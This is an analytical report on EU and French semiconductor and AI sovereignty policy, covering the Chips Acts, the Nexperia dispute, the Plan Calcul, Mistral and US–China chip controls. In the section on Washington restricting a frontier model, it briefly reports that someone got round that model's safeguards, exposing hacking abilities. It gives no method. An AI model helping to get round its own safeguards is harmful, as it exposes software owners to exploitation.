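The European Union (EU) has far less money of its own for chips than Japan has committed to Rapidus alone. Its influence comes mostly from law, because it decides when its 27 member states may subsidise a plant. By February 2022 the pandemic chip shortage had pushed German car production back to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). That month the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, presented the European Chips Act to give national spending some common aims. The Act took effect in September 2023.

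### The 2023 Chips Act

The Act has three pillars. Pillar I pays for shared research facilities, chiefly pilot lines, where firms can test a new process before anyone builds a factory for it. Pillar II sets out when governments may subsidise "first-of-a-kind" plants, which bring the EU a process or product it does not yet have. Pillar III sets up a system for monitoring supply and, in a declared crisis, lets the Commission demand information from firms, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and order certain plants to serve critical customers first.

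The Commission announced at least €43 billion of policy-driven investment by 2030 and expected companies to add about as much. The auditors found that the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion of this. National governments and companies control most of the rest, and the Commission has no mandate to coordinate national subsidies. "Europe's motive" is therefore shorthand for the motives of many national governments as well as those of the Commission, which writes the plans.

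### The 20% target

The Act sets no measurable target for any pillar. Commission staff planned to judge it by an aim from the EU's 2021 digital strategy, which was for the EU to make at least 20% by value of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, cited this aim in its response to the auditors.

The target and its starting point measure different things. The Commission's starting point of 10% in 2020 was EU-based companies' share of revenue across the whole chip supply chain. The EU could make nothing finer than 22 nanometres that year, so it started from zero in cutting-edge chips, which the strategy defines as those below 5 nanometres.

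A share of world revenue is also a poor measure of resilience. ASML could raise Europe's share by selling more machines to Taiwan, but European carmakers would be just as short of chips if Taiwan were blockaded. Prices affect the share too. The world chip market was worth $796 billion in 2025 and should reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, mostly because of AI, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). If European firms had 10% of that market in 2025 and sold 10% more in 2026, their share would still fall below 6%.

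The target fits the efficiency motive little better, since a government can buy market share with subsidies that never pay for themselves. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives consultants' estimates that making chips costs about 16% less in the United States and Japan than in the EU, and even less in Taiwan, South Korea and China. A planner who cared only about productivity would back what Europe already does well, such as lithography machines and power chips, and would accept a fall in Europe's overall share.

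The auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%. It would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity, and the Commission forecast a share of 11.7% in 2030. ASML estimated in 2022 that reaching 20% would take $264 billion in investment, compared with $66 billion to stay at 8%. ASML sells machines to new fabs, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the EU's experience also suggests that gaining share is hard. After a 2013 strategy, European capacity grew by 63% in a decade, but Europe's share still declined. The Commission never fully evaluated why, and it proposed the Chips Act without a full impact assessment, citing urgency.

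The auditors also noted that Europe's main supply problems during the pandemic had not involved cutting-edge chips, the type covered by the headline target. In a 2022 survey, European companies said they expected to need mostly chips of 65 to 90 nanometres.

### What became of the plants

By the end of 2025 the Commission had approved 11 first-of-a-kind projects, worth €31.6 billion in public and private investment. These did not include the plants most likely to help meet the 20% target. At the time of the auditors' review, only two of the 13 projects under way or in discussion would have made chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker planning them had put both on hold. Intel has since cancelled its leading-edge plant in Magdeburg, Germany.

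| Plant | Product | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Magdeburg (Germany) | Leading-edge logic chips | Cancelled |
| ESMC, led by TSMC, Dresden (Germany) | 28/22 nm chips, later 16/12 nm | Fully operational in 2028 |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania (Italy) | Silicon carbide power chips | Moving from construction to production |
| Silicon Box, Novara (Italy) | Advanced packaging | Due by 2030 |
| Intel, Leixlip (Ireland) | 3 nm chips for Intel's own products | Running, at about 35,000 wafers a month |

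Most of the remaining projects serve carmakers and industrial firms, so Intel's withdrawal left Europe with a programme closer to a security hedge than the one it had planned. The Taiwanese ownership of the largest investment is evidence against autarky as a motive, as it was in Arizona and Kumamoto.

The Commission expects EU capacity to rise by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030. Other regions are building just as fast, so Europe's share of world capacity would stay at 8.1%. That would miss the 20% target, but a carmaker in Bavaria would still have more suppliers nearby.

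### The Nexperia dispute

In the autumn of 2025 a trade dispute tested how well Europe had protected its chip supply. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Cars contain hundreds of them. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law on the availability of goods to gain the power to block or reverse decisions that could harm the company or Europe's supply. A court in Amsterdam ordered interim measures the next day. Shortly afterwards, China imposed export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites.

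Nexperia made wafers in Europe and sent many of them to China for packaging. The Chinese controls stopped the finished chips from coming back. Carmakers in several EU countries warned that they might have to stop production, and other industries that use the same parts faced delays. China eased the controls in early November, but supplies remained uncertain. The Commission cites a Japan Times report from December that Honda was about to halt plants in Japan and China for lack of chips.

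The Commission puts the lost output in Europe at about €5 billion. That figure was originally an industry warning, made during the crisis, about what the last quarter of 2025 could cost. The Commission sometimes repeats it as a measured loss, but it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude.

Europe's subsidies had done little about this dependence. They went mostly to fabs, and Nexperia's European fabs were working normally. The one packaging plant among the Commission's flagship projects, in Novara, is for advanced packages that combine several chips, not for cheap transistors. The first-of-a-kind rule also discouraged governments from subsidizing packaging plants for simple chips, because the process is nothing new. The Commission maintains that the rule already allowed such projects if they had some innovative element, but admits that governments were unsure of this and hesitated.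 The emergency powers were also incomplete, since the Commission cannot impose priority orders before 2028.

Europe's supply of power chips, sensors and microcontrollers looked fairly safe, since the Commission considers European fabs well matched to the needs of European industry in these chips. The weak point was packaging, as it was for the plants in Arizona and Kumamoto. About 58% of the world's contract packaging and testing plants are in China and Taiwan.

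By the insurance calculation, preventing a cut-off like this one would be worth about €500 million a year if it happened once in ten years (10% of €5 billion). The Chinese controls blocked shipments for about a month, and simple chips are small, cheap and slow to become outdated, so carmakers could have covered most of the gap by keeping two or three months' supply in stock. This would cost far less than building a new packaging industry. It would not help much in a long conflict, for which Europe would need packaging plants of its own or in friendly countries.

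The dispute also fits Christie and Wigell's observation that states retaliate where the other side depends on them. The Dutch government acted to protect supply, and China responded by cutting off that supply. A government that takes control of a foreign-owned firm should therefore weigh the risk of retaliation against the security it hopes to gain.

### Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2023 Chips Act that keeps its three pillars. The text published by the Council of the European Union makes "technological sovereignty" the central aim and describes it as preserving Europe's ability to choose its own path and reducing excessive dependencies. The Commission prepared a full impact assessment, which it had not done for the 2023 Act, so its reasoning is clearer this time.

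The Commission identifies two problems. Europe depends too heavily on other countries for the design and manufacture of chips, and it is badly prepared for a crisis. It attributes these problems to five drivers:

- geopolitical tension, which leads states to use supply chains as weapons
- weak European design and manufacturing
- too little support for start-ups that want to grow
- low European demand for advanced European chips
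- authorities' poor knowledge of the supply chain

It then compares a baseline, in which the 2023 Act continues unchanged, with two packages of measures. The smaller package would improve conditions for business by increasing research funding, extending the first-of-a-kind rule to the whole supply chain, speeding up permits, paying for training, and giving a quality label to regions that support the industry. Companies would also share supply data on a common platform, and the Commission could ask for information before a crisis as well as during one.

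A government interested mainly in efficiency would start by shortening permitting and design, which is cheap to do. The Commission estimates that these steps take about seven and a half months longer in the EU than in competing countries. If each year of delay adds 5% to a project's cost, the extra time adds €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion fab.

The Commission prefers the larger package, "strategic sovereignty", which adds three measures to everything in the smaller one. The EU would put its own money into "strategic projects", including factories. Public bodies would be early customers for new European chips. Buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders where their chips come from and favour chips from the EU or from countries it considers equally reliable, a group defined by trade agreements and similar ties. The Commission rates the two packages as about equally efficient in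 results per euro. It chose the larger one because it would do more to reduce dependence, which suggests a security motive.

The EU calls bringing the whole supply chain to Europe neither realistic nor desirable, so it is not pursuing autarky. There is also little sign that it seeks primacy. The Commission estimates chip consumption in critical sectors at €25.6 billion in 2025, of which defence accounts for only €0.4 billion. Officials often mention defence, but mainly because they want secure access to chips for existing needs.

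### Costs and benefits

The EU has not yet agreed its budget for 2028–2034, so the Commission used an illustrative sum of €40 billion for fabs. Governments and the EU would pay €15 billion of this. The Commission considered two ways to spend the €40 billion.

| | Same mix of chips as today | Mix including one leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Extra mature wafers a month | 222,000 | about 83,000 |
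| Extra leading-edge wafers a month | 0 | 25,000 |
| Extra revenue a year | up to €6.6 billion | up to €11.5 billion |

By these figures, Europe would give up about 139,000 mature wafers a month to gain 25,000 leading-edge ones. Someone worried about car factories would choose the mature wafers, while someone worried about AI or attracted by a growing market would choose the leading-edge ones. The Commission wants to give priority to leading-edge fabrication, advanced packaging and memory. Its security reason is that a cut-off would stop Europe from building AI infrastructure, and its commercial reason is that this part of the market is growing fastest.

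As an economic investment, the programme pays back slowly. The Commission expects €380–662 million a year in extra taxes and social contributions, so governments would need 23 to 39 years to recover €15 billion. It is also an expensive way to create jobs, with 4,700 to 7,300 direct jobs in the modelling, or at best one for every €2 million of public money. A later passage gives the upper estimate as a minimum, "at least 7,300". The industry already expects a shortage of technical staff.

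The case therefore rests on security, where the numbers are weakest. The Commission warns that more than €1.5 trillion of yearly output could be at risk in the worst case, but that is the entire output of the vehicle and machinery industries. It puts losses from the 2021–22 shortage at over €100 billion for carmakers alone in one passage and at €50–100 billion for the whole economy in another. It gives no probability for a cut-off. If the new plants ran for ten years and the yearly chance of a cut-off were 2%, they would have to prevent €75 billion of losses in a cut-off to justify €15 billion as insurance alone. They might do so if they made the chips that European factories use, but a single leading-edge fab would have prevented little of the damage in 2021 or in the Nexperia dispute. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes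 that the benefits outweigh the costs over the medium to long term.

### Objections and progress

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the assessment for the European Chips Act 2.0 in January 2026. Both of its opinions appear in its *Impact assessment / European Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Board complained that the draft did not define how much sovereignty Europe wanted in each type of chip, did not make the total cost clear, and ignored the risk of wasting money. It also doubted the need to stimulate European demand when demand for chips was already strong.

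In March the Board approved a revised draft "with reservations". It still wanted evidence for the objectives and a better analysis of waste and of Europe's lasting cost disadvantage. The published assessment only partly meets these demands. Its table of contents lists a section on "risks and unintended consequences" that is missing from the main text. The assessment also sets out three specific objectives but later refers to four.

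The Board's question about sovereignty in each type of chip matters most for judging motives, because a hedge protects against a particular loss. The Commission's proposed indicators don't address it. They include Europe's share of world chip revenue, which has the same weakness as the 20% target, but none measures how quickly supply would recover after a cut-off.

The proposal is still before the European Parliament's industry committee. In November, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) criticised the assessment for vague objectives and too little detail on how the law would fit with other EU policies. On 4 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, called for Parliament and the Council to agree quickly, according to the European Commission's account of a meeting with chip firms in Helsinki.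 The larger package also needs an EU chip budget at least ten times the present one.

### How state-aid law shapes the reasons given

EU treaties forbid state aid that distorts competition between member states, with some exceptions. Governments that subsidise chip plants usually rely on the exception for aid that helps develop an economic activity. To qualify under the Chips Act, a plant has to bring something new to Europe, and it should not displace private investment. A government that only wants a second source of ordinary chips must therefore identify something innovative about the plant in its application.

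Several countries can also jointly subsidise research and first production through "important projects of common European interest", if the benefits spread across the EU. The Commission approved €1.9 billion in 2018 and €8.1 billion in 2023 for such projects in microelectronics. Here too, the application has to be about innovation, whatever the government's main reason for paying.

The Chips Acts face a similar constraint. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission bases both laws on its powers over industrial competitiveness and the internal market. Datasets of stated motives therefore call for caution, because a European subsidy labelled "competitiveness" may be a security hedge that had to be justified on economic grounds.

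Under the 2026 proposal, the Commission would consider resilience as well as innovation when judging a first-of-a-kind project, including one for mature chips. European governments would then probably cite security much more often, though part of that increase would come from being able to give a reason they already had.

### Governments and firms

All 27 member states have joined a "Semicon Coalition" that calls for prosperity, indispensability and resilience. These goals correspond roughly to efficiency, leverage over others and hedging, so every government could sign without deciding which it wanted most. Their actions differ more than their stated goals. Germany offered €5 billion to the TSMC-led plant that will supply its carmakers. Italy has backed power chips and packaging. The Netherlands, home of ASML, used emergency powers to keep control of a firm.

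Governments also differ in what they can afford. The auditors found more than 400 state-aid grants, worth €1.6 billion up to January 2022, to the ten chip companies they checked. France and Germany provided 83% of the money. Looser state-aid rules help governments that can pay, and the others have more reason to want EU funds. None of the governments the auditors visited had a plan to increase leading-edge production, and both officials and chipmakers treated the 20% target as an aspiration.

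About 40% of the chip-buying firms that answered the Commission's consultation had run short in the previous one to two years. But chip buyers do not want supply security to mean more expensive parts or more paperwork. *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, from the engineering and technology trade body Orgalim, opposes general local-content rules and compulsory reporting on supply chains. The Commission and governments have asked companies to provide information about their stocks and suppliers voluntarily, but learned too little to identify the dangerous dependencies. Start-ups mostly want customers, so they support public purchasing.

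### The AI gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories are to be very large computing centres for developing advanced AI models, funded by both public and private money. In June 2026 the Commission planned up to five, backed by €20 billion, with 100 megawatts of computing capacity each.

These centres will run almost entirely on imported processors. American firms sold 96% of the AI chips bought in the EU in 2024, and plants in Taiwan and South Korea make such chips. Five sites would need about 500,000 processors, by the Commission's rule of thumb of one kilowatt per processor.

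The gigafactories are a better hedge against losing foreign cloud services than against losing imported chips. If an American company or the US government cut off cloud services, European researchers and firms could keep working on machines in Europe. If the United States stopped exporting processors, the gigafactories could keep using those already installed, but they could not expand and would fall behind within a few years. Export restrictions are a plausible risk, since a US rule announced in January 2025 and later withdrawn would have limited some member states' access to AI chips.

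The efficiency case for the gigafactories is that they would give start-ups and universities computing power they could not otherwise afford. But the Commission expects demand for data-centre capacity in the EU to grow from 12 gigawatts to 61.5 gigawatts by 2036, and five gigafactories would supply only half a gigawatt. Private companies will build most of the rest.

The Commission also hopes to use the gigafactories as a first customer for European AI chips. If they set aside 5% of their capacity, designers could test about 25,000 processors there and then look for other buyers. This plan applies the learning argument for subsidy to chip design. Until Europe has a leading-edge foundry, though, an Asian plant would have to make the chips.

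The Commission proposed a cloud and AI development act on the same day as Chips Act 2.0. It expects the act to encourage private investment in data centres and create demand for chips that European designers could one day meet. Until then, more data centres will mean more imported processors, so the policy, like Japan's plans for robots, increases the dependence that other subsidies are supposed to reduce.

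The proposed rule on public purchasing would not change this, because the EU would count American suppliers as equally reliable. The Commission notes that nearly all the chips in European data centres already come from suppliers that would qualify. The rule would mainly keep out cheap Chinese chips in industry, energy and transport. Yet the Commission warns in the same assessment that if Washington applied its export controls on design software to Europe, they would severely limit Europe's ability to design advanced chips. Europe is hedging much more firmly against China than against the United States, although it depends on American technology for nearly all its AI computing.

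## France: national computing and AI from 1966 to today

For sixty years, France has tried to depend less on American computing. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, or computing plan, after an American company took control of France's main computer maker and the US government refused to license the export of a powerful computer for France's nuclear programme.

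### The refused computer

De Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons outside NATO's command, which Washington opposed. According to a historian's seminar slides, *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), President Kennedy made American help depend on French nuclear policy and on France's integration into NATO in August 1963. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) then made it official policy to oppose new national nuclear forces outside a NATO force.

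In 1964 Control Data and IBM announced much faster computers. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which does both civil research and weapons design, wanted one. American officials were torn over such sales. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk*, Rusk weighed the harm of interfering in trade with France against the risk of making the United States look like a major supplier of the French weapons programme. In May 1965 the US government refused the export licence.

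The full ban lasted about seventeen months. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civil side could buy large American computers but its military division could not. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968.

### Bull and the national computer company

Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, ran short of money in the early 1960s. The government at first blocked an American purchase and looked for French investors, but in 1964 it let General Electric take control.

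Under the Plan Calcul, the government set up a computing office, a research institute and a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed from smaller French firms. It passed over Bull, which had more customers than any of those firms, because Bull was by then under American control. That would have been a strange choice for a government interested only in efficiency, so it is good evidence that the government wanted autonomy.

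CII's products suggest that the plan was not a security hedge. Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan's goal as medium-sized business computers and its ideas for a large scientific machine as very vague. French firms could already buy business computers from IBM without trouble over licences. A hedge for the weapons laboratories would have begun with a few very fast machines for a single customer. The American refusal helped win support for a national programme, but the programme did not set out to replace what Washington had refused. Some of CII's first computers were even American designs built under licence.

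CII never became a normal business. The article *Plan Calcul* (2022), which draws on French archives, describes how the government wanted to avoid running an arsenal, a state-run supplier to the state, but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. The government committed several hundred million francs in the first five years. CII sold mainly in France, while IBM spread its costs over customers around the world. France also had plenty of foreign machines. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

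In 1975 the government gave up on keeping CII independent. Time magazine reported that the government had approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the American-controlled successor of the firm it had passed over. French shareholders held 53% of the merged company, but France did not keep its technical independence. The state promised the company 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years.

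### What the denial achieved

France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968 without the computer it had been denied. In the mid-1970s the CEA's military division ordered a newer machine, the Control Data 7600, after the US defence department indicated it had no objection. According to a State Department document, IBM protested because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden.

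*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception in 1976. Kissinger argued that without the 7600, the French might combine several weaker American computers they already had, and that a refusal might slow their nuclear work "somewhat" but would not prevent it. He wanted closer military cooperation with France, which gave him a reason to play down the value of a refusal. The order itself shows that ten years after the Plan Calcul began, the French customer with the strongest need for a French-made supercomputer still wanted an American one.

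France later built a much narrower but more successful hedge. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and came to rely on simulation. The CEA says its military division began helping to design its own supercomputers because it needed permanent and unhindered access to them. The division's computing power grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years. Bull, by then French again, built the machines from the mid-2000s. Unlike CII, it had a customer that knew exactly what it needed and kept ordering it. But the processors came from Intel, so France still could not build the computers' most important part. In July 2025 Atos, which had bought Bull, agreed to sell the supercomputer business to the French state for up to €410 million.

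### France 2030 and the Crolles plant

Current policy also began as a general industrial plan. President Emmanuel Macron announced France 2030 in October 2021. It brings together €54 billion for goals ranging from small nuclear reactors to new medicines, including about €5 billion for electronics and €2.5 billion for AI. Most of the goals concern new products and markets, which fits the efficiency motive, although officials also talk about independence.

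The government intended more than half of the electronics money for one plant. In July 2022 the French-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry whose main owner is an Abu Dhabi state fund, announced a joint chip plant at Crolles, near Grenoble. The state offered €2.9 billion of the €7.5 billion cost. The plant was to make up to 620,000 wafers a year, 58% of them for GlobalFoundries. By early 2025 GlobalFoundries had paused its part, while ST continued to expand its own production lines.

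Crolles makes more sense as a hedge than the Plan Calcul did. Its chips, no finer than 18 nanometres, are the kind European car and machinery makers use, and both companies promised to fill priority orders first in a shortage. But ST packages many of its chips in Asia, the same weakness that the Nexperia dispute exposed. The government also depends, as at Kumamoto, on a private partner that builds only what it expects to sell.

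### The €109 billion

In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre plan from the month before. The two are about the same size per person, at roughly €1,600 and $1,500.

Very little of this is French public money. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion for a large computing campus, the Canadian investor Brookfield €20 billion, the British-based cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion and Amazon €6 billion. These four pledges come to €66–86 billion, or 61–79% of the total, and there were other foreign investors. French contributions, such as €3 billion from the telecoms group Iliad, were much smaller.

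Some of the pledged computing capacity is not yet running. The Emirati-backed campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, is planned to have 1,400 megawatts, but its backers do not expect to open it until 2028. Mistral, the leading French developer of AI models, had a 44-megawatt data centre partly running at Bruyères-le-Châtel by June 2026, according to ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026). The first deployment has 18,000 of Nvidia's GB200 systems. AInauten's *France Advances Europe’s AI Future With NVIDIA Technologies* attributes these figures to Nvidia, which sold the chips and benefits from the publicity.

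If each system is the standard unit with two graphics processors, Mistral has about 36,000 processors there. That is a lot for a European company, but about a fifteenth of the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American site. Mistral hopes to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027.

### Mistral and the state

Three French researchers founded Mistral in 2023. The Dutch toolmaker ASML bought about 11% of it in September 2025 for €1.3 billion, and American funds and Nvidia also own shares. Many of Mistral's models are **open-weight**, meaning anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run the model on their own machines.

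The French government is one of Mistral's customers. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets all its services use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The civil service has also tested an assistant based on the company's models.

The military agreement is among the clearest French examples of a security hedge, because the armed forces could keep using a model held on their own machines even if every foreign supplier withdrew. In return, they accept some loss of quality, because American and Chinese companies have produced virtually all of the world's top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington.

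### Four meanings of "French"

A data centre can count as French because French investors own it, because it stands in France, because only French or European authorities can give its operator orders, or because it works without foreign technology. All the projects in this table are in France, but they differ in the other three respects.

| Project | Owners or funders | Legal power over the operator | Foreign technology |
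|---|---|---|---|
| Crolles, ST's part | ST, whose largest shareholders are the French and Italian states | Mainly European | Some manufacturing tools |
| Mistral's data centre | French company with Dutch and American investors | Mainly French | Nvidia processors |
| Fouju campus (planned) | Emirati fund, French state bank, Mistral and Nvidia | French, with foreign owners open to pressure at home | Nvidia processors |
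| Amazon's data centres | Amazon | French and American | Cloud software and most chips |
| Adastra2, a public supercomputer | French public bodies | French | AMD processors in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise system |

If the US government ordered American cloud companies to stop serving France, legal control of data centres would matter more than their location. A data centre outside Paris would be no help if its operator had to obey the order. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. To reduce its exposure to US orders, France offers a security certificate for cloud services that limits foreign shareholdings. A company controlled by the French defence firm Thales has earned the certificate for a service that runs Google's software. The service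 is protected against US orders to its operator but still depends on updates from the US.

Technical independence would matter most if the United States stopped selling AI processors, or if a blockade of Taiwan stopped anyone from making them. Mistral, Amazon and the public laboratories would be left with the chips they had, as would the EU's gigafactories, and French ownership would give no protection. An official French document nonetheless lists Adastra and two other supercomputers as strengthening the country's "strategic autonomy".

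Foreign ownership matters most before a site is built, because the investor can still back out. Once a data centre is running, a government can try to take control of it in an emergency, as the Dutch government did with the chipmaker Nexperia, though this risks retaliation.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, make a similar distinction between storing data in a country and controlling it. They also propose an index of sovereignty:

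S = w_D × D + w_C × C + w_M × M + w_N × N

D, C, M and N are scores between 0 and 1 for control over data, compute, models and norms (such as local languages and values), and the weights w add up to 1. The index is useful for planning a budget but can mislead in a crisis. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, models and norms but only 0.2 on compute gets 0.725, which looks comfortable, but if its chip supply fails, its compute score matters more than the average. Singh and Sengupta partly allow for this by making control over models depend on data and compute together. They conclude that countries should manage their dependence rather than try to end it. Both work for Accenture, a consulting firm with a large cloud business, though they write in a personal capacity.

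### When Washington switched off a model

In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The reported reason was that someone had found a way round the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on 1 July foreign users regained access to Fable.

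Export controls had previously covered chips and model weights, but not the use of models running in the United States. The first order made no exception for allies. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally, because no American promise could fully rule out a cut-off.

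They recommend what they call inference sovereignty, in which a state runs open-weight or licensed models on machines it controls, at an estimated cost of between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They do not conclude that every state should train its own frontier model. They cite forecasts that a single leading model will cost $1–3 billion by late 2027, and training costs have been rising by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Mistral's whole funding round of September 2025, €1.7 billion, would pay for about one such model.

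This option makes sense as insurance. Suppose the machines cost $200 million and last five years, and a cut-off like the one in June happens once every five years. The machines would break even if they prevented $200 million of losses per cut-off, which is only about 0.1% of what the French economy produces in the 19 days between the order and Fable's return.

But the fallback has to be good enough. In July 2026, British and American government testers had leading models try to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. A country defending its networks with weaker models could be at a disadvantage against attackers using stronger ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise states to keep their own copies of Chinese open-weight models, because the US government was reportedly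 considering limits on them. France has an advantage because some of the usable models are French.

### France among the sovereign AI programmes

By June 2026, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index listed 184 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. A project qualifies only if it has substantial public money and an explicit link to national strategy, so most of the €109 billion does not qualify. About 63% of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all the listed projects have a declared American partner. France's dependence on Nvidia and AMD is therefore common.

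France is unusual in supplying models that national AI projects build on. According to consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Mistral's models account for 7 of the 36 cases in which a national project names the existing model it builds on, and Meta's Llama accounts for 14. By the summer of 2026 Mistral shared second place with Google's Gemma, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). This position resembles the indispensability that Japan seeks, and it brings France influence and future customers. But it gives France almost no leverage, because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded.

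India and the UAE have made comparable bargains. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, describes a supercomputer in India that combines Emirati money, American chips and Indian rules on data. The Fouju campus would have a similar arrangement. Joshi calls this approach "managed interdependence" and considers full sovereignty unrealistic for most countries. But such bargains can reduce a country's independence. After Washington restricted exports to the UAE in 2023 over its ties to Chinese firms, the UAE cut back those ties and came to rely more heavily on the United States. A French government that depends on both Emirati money and American chips would have to satisfy both partners.

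### Autonomy, growth or prestige

Based on official documents and speeches, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes France's main motive as technological sovereignty, whereas it finds "national interest" in the United States and China. In November 2025, for example, Macron called for sovereignty criteria in choosing the EU's AI gigafactories and for a European preference in public purchasing. But CSET's categories cannot separate security hedging from a wish for growth, because "national interest" covers both security and prosperity. A European preference would also help Mistral win customers, whatever the reason for it.

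The investment drive fits a growth motive better than a security one. A government worried mainly about American power would not count €6 billion from Amazon as a success. France has spare electricity to offer investors. Its nuclear plants helped it export a record 89 terawatt-hours, net of imports, in 2024. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, so the surplus could supply about ten of them. But European industry pays roughly twice as much for power as American industry does.

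French public bodies also gave economic reasons for leaving American software before they cited sovereignty. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, lists European public bodies that switched. The four French bodies that did so before 2020, including the gendarmerie and the National Assembly, cited cost, flexibility or the risk of being tied to one vendor. The only later French example, the city of Lyon in 2025, cited digital sovereignty and the environment. Sarkar chose the cases to show variety, so they don't show how common each reason is.

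Prestige is harder to test as a motive because governments rarely admit to it. A government seeking prestige would announce large totals, compare itself with the leaders and worry less about what gets built. The comparison with Stargate and the timing of the announcement, on the eve of a summit in Paris, both fit this. France also does well in international rankings. The Belfer Center (2025) ranks it sixth in critical technologies and cites two AI rankings that put it fourth and fifth, but warns that France urgently needs more compute. Kissinger noticed the same mixture of motives in 1976, writing that the French attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the Control Data machine.

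The autonomy motive is strongest in nuclear simulation and military AI, where the state is the user and losing foreign supply would do the most harm. In these fields France has paid for French suppliers and for machines under its own control. Growth explains far more of the money, most of which belongs to foreign investors who expect a profit. Prestige probably affects the size of the announcements more than the choice of projects. The €109 billion is a poor measure of how determined France is to break away from the United States, since much of it will buy American chips.

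## How the United States and China have read and answered each other

France can fill its new data centres with American processors because the US government allows their export. Chinese companies have been less sure of their supply since 2018, when a US order nearly put ZTE out of business. Since then, the US and Chinese governments have usually described their own restrictions as defensive and the other's as aggressive.

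### ZTE and Huawei

In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to selling American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE's products depended on American chips, so the company soon stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and President Trump complained that too many people in China were losing their jobs.

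Washington said it was enforcing sanctions law, and the quick settlement supports this, since a government trying to destroy a competitor would hardly have rescued it. Chinese leaders paid more attention to how easily Washington had stopped a large company from operating. On a visit to Wuhan that April, Xi Jinping said China should drop its illusions and rely on itself for key technology.

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to listed companies without a licence. The government cited alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran and a risk to national security. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign plants make for Huawei with American tools, so TSMC stopped supplying the company. Chinese officials called this an abuse of the idea of national security and announced their own blacklist of "unreliable" foreign firms.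 Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021. The company had been spending about $11 billion a year on American components, and it now depended on Chinese suppliers succeeding.

### The CHIPS Act and the October 2022 controls

When President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, the White House said it would lower costs, create jobs, strengthen supply chains and counter China. China's foreign ministry said the law would distort supply chains and reflected Cold War thinking. Most of the law fits a hedge or a jobs programme. The exception is a condition that bars firms that take the money from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, which does little for American supply but slows a rival.

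A month later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and of tools for advanced chip plants, and barred Americans from working for such plants there without permission. It said the aim was to keep the technology out of weapons and mass surveillance. China complained to the World Trade Organization, and Nvidia designed a slightly slower chip that it could still sell there.

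The October rules can't be a security hedge, because they do nothing to protect American supply. Keeping the largest possible lead over a rival is close to the definition of a primacy motive, even if officials wanted that lead for safety.

### Minerals against chips

Over the next three years the two governments traded restrictions on goods that the other could not easily replace.

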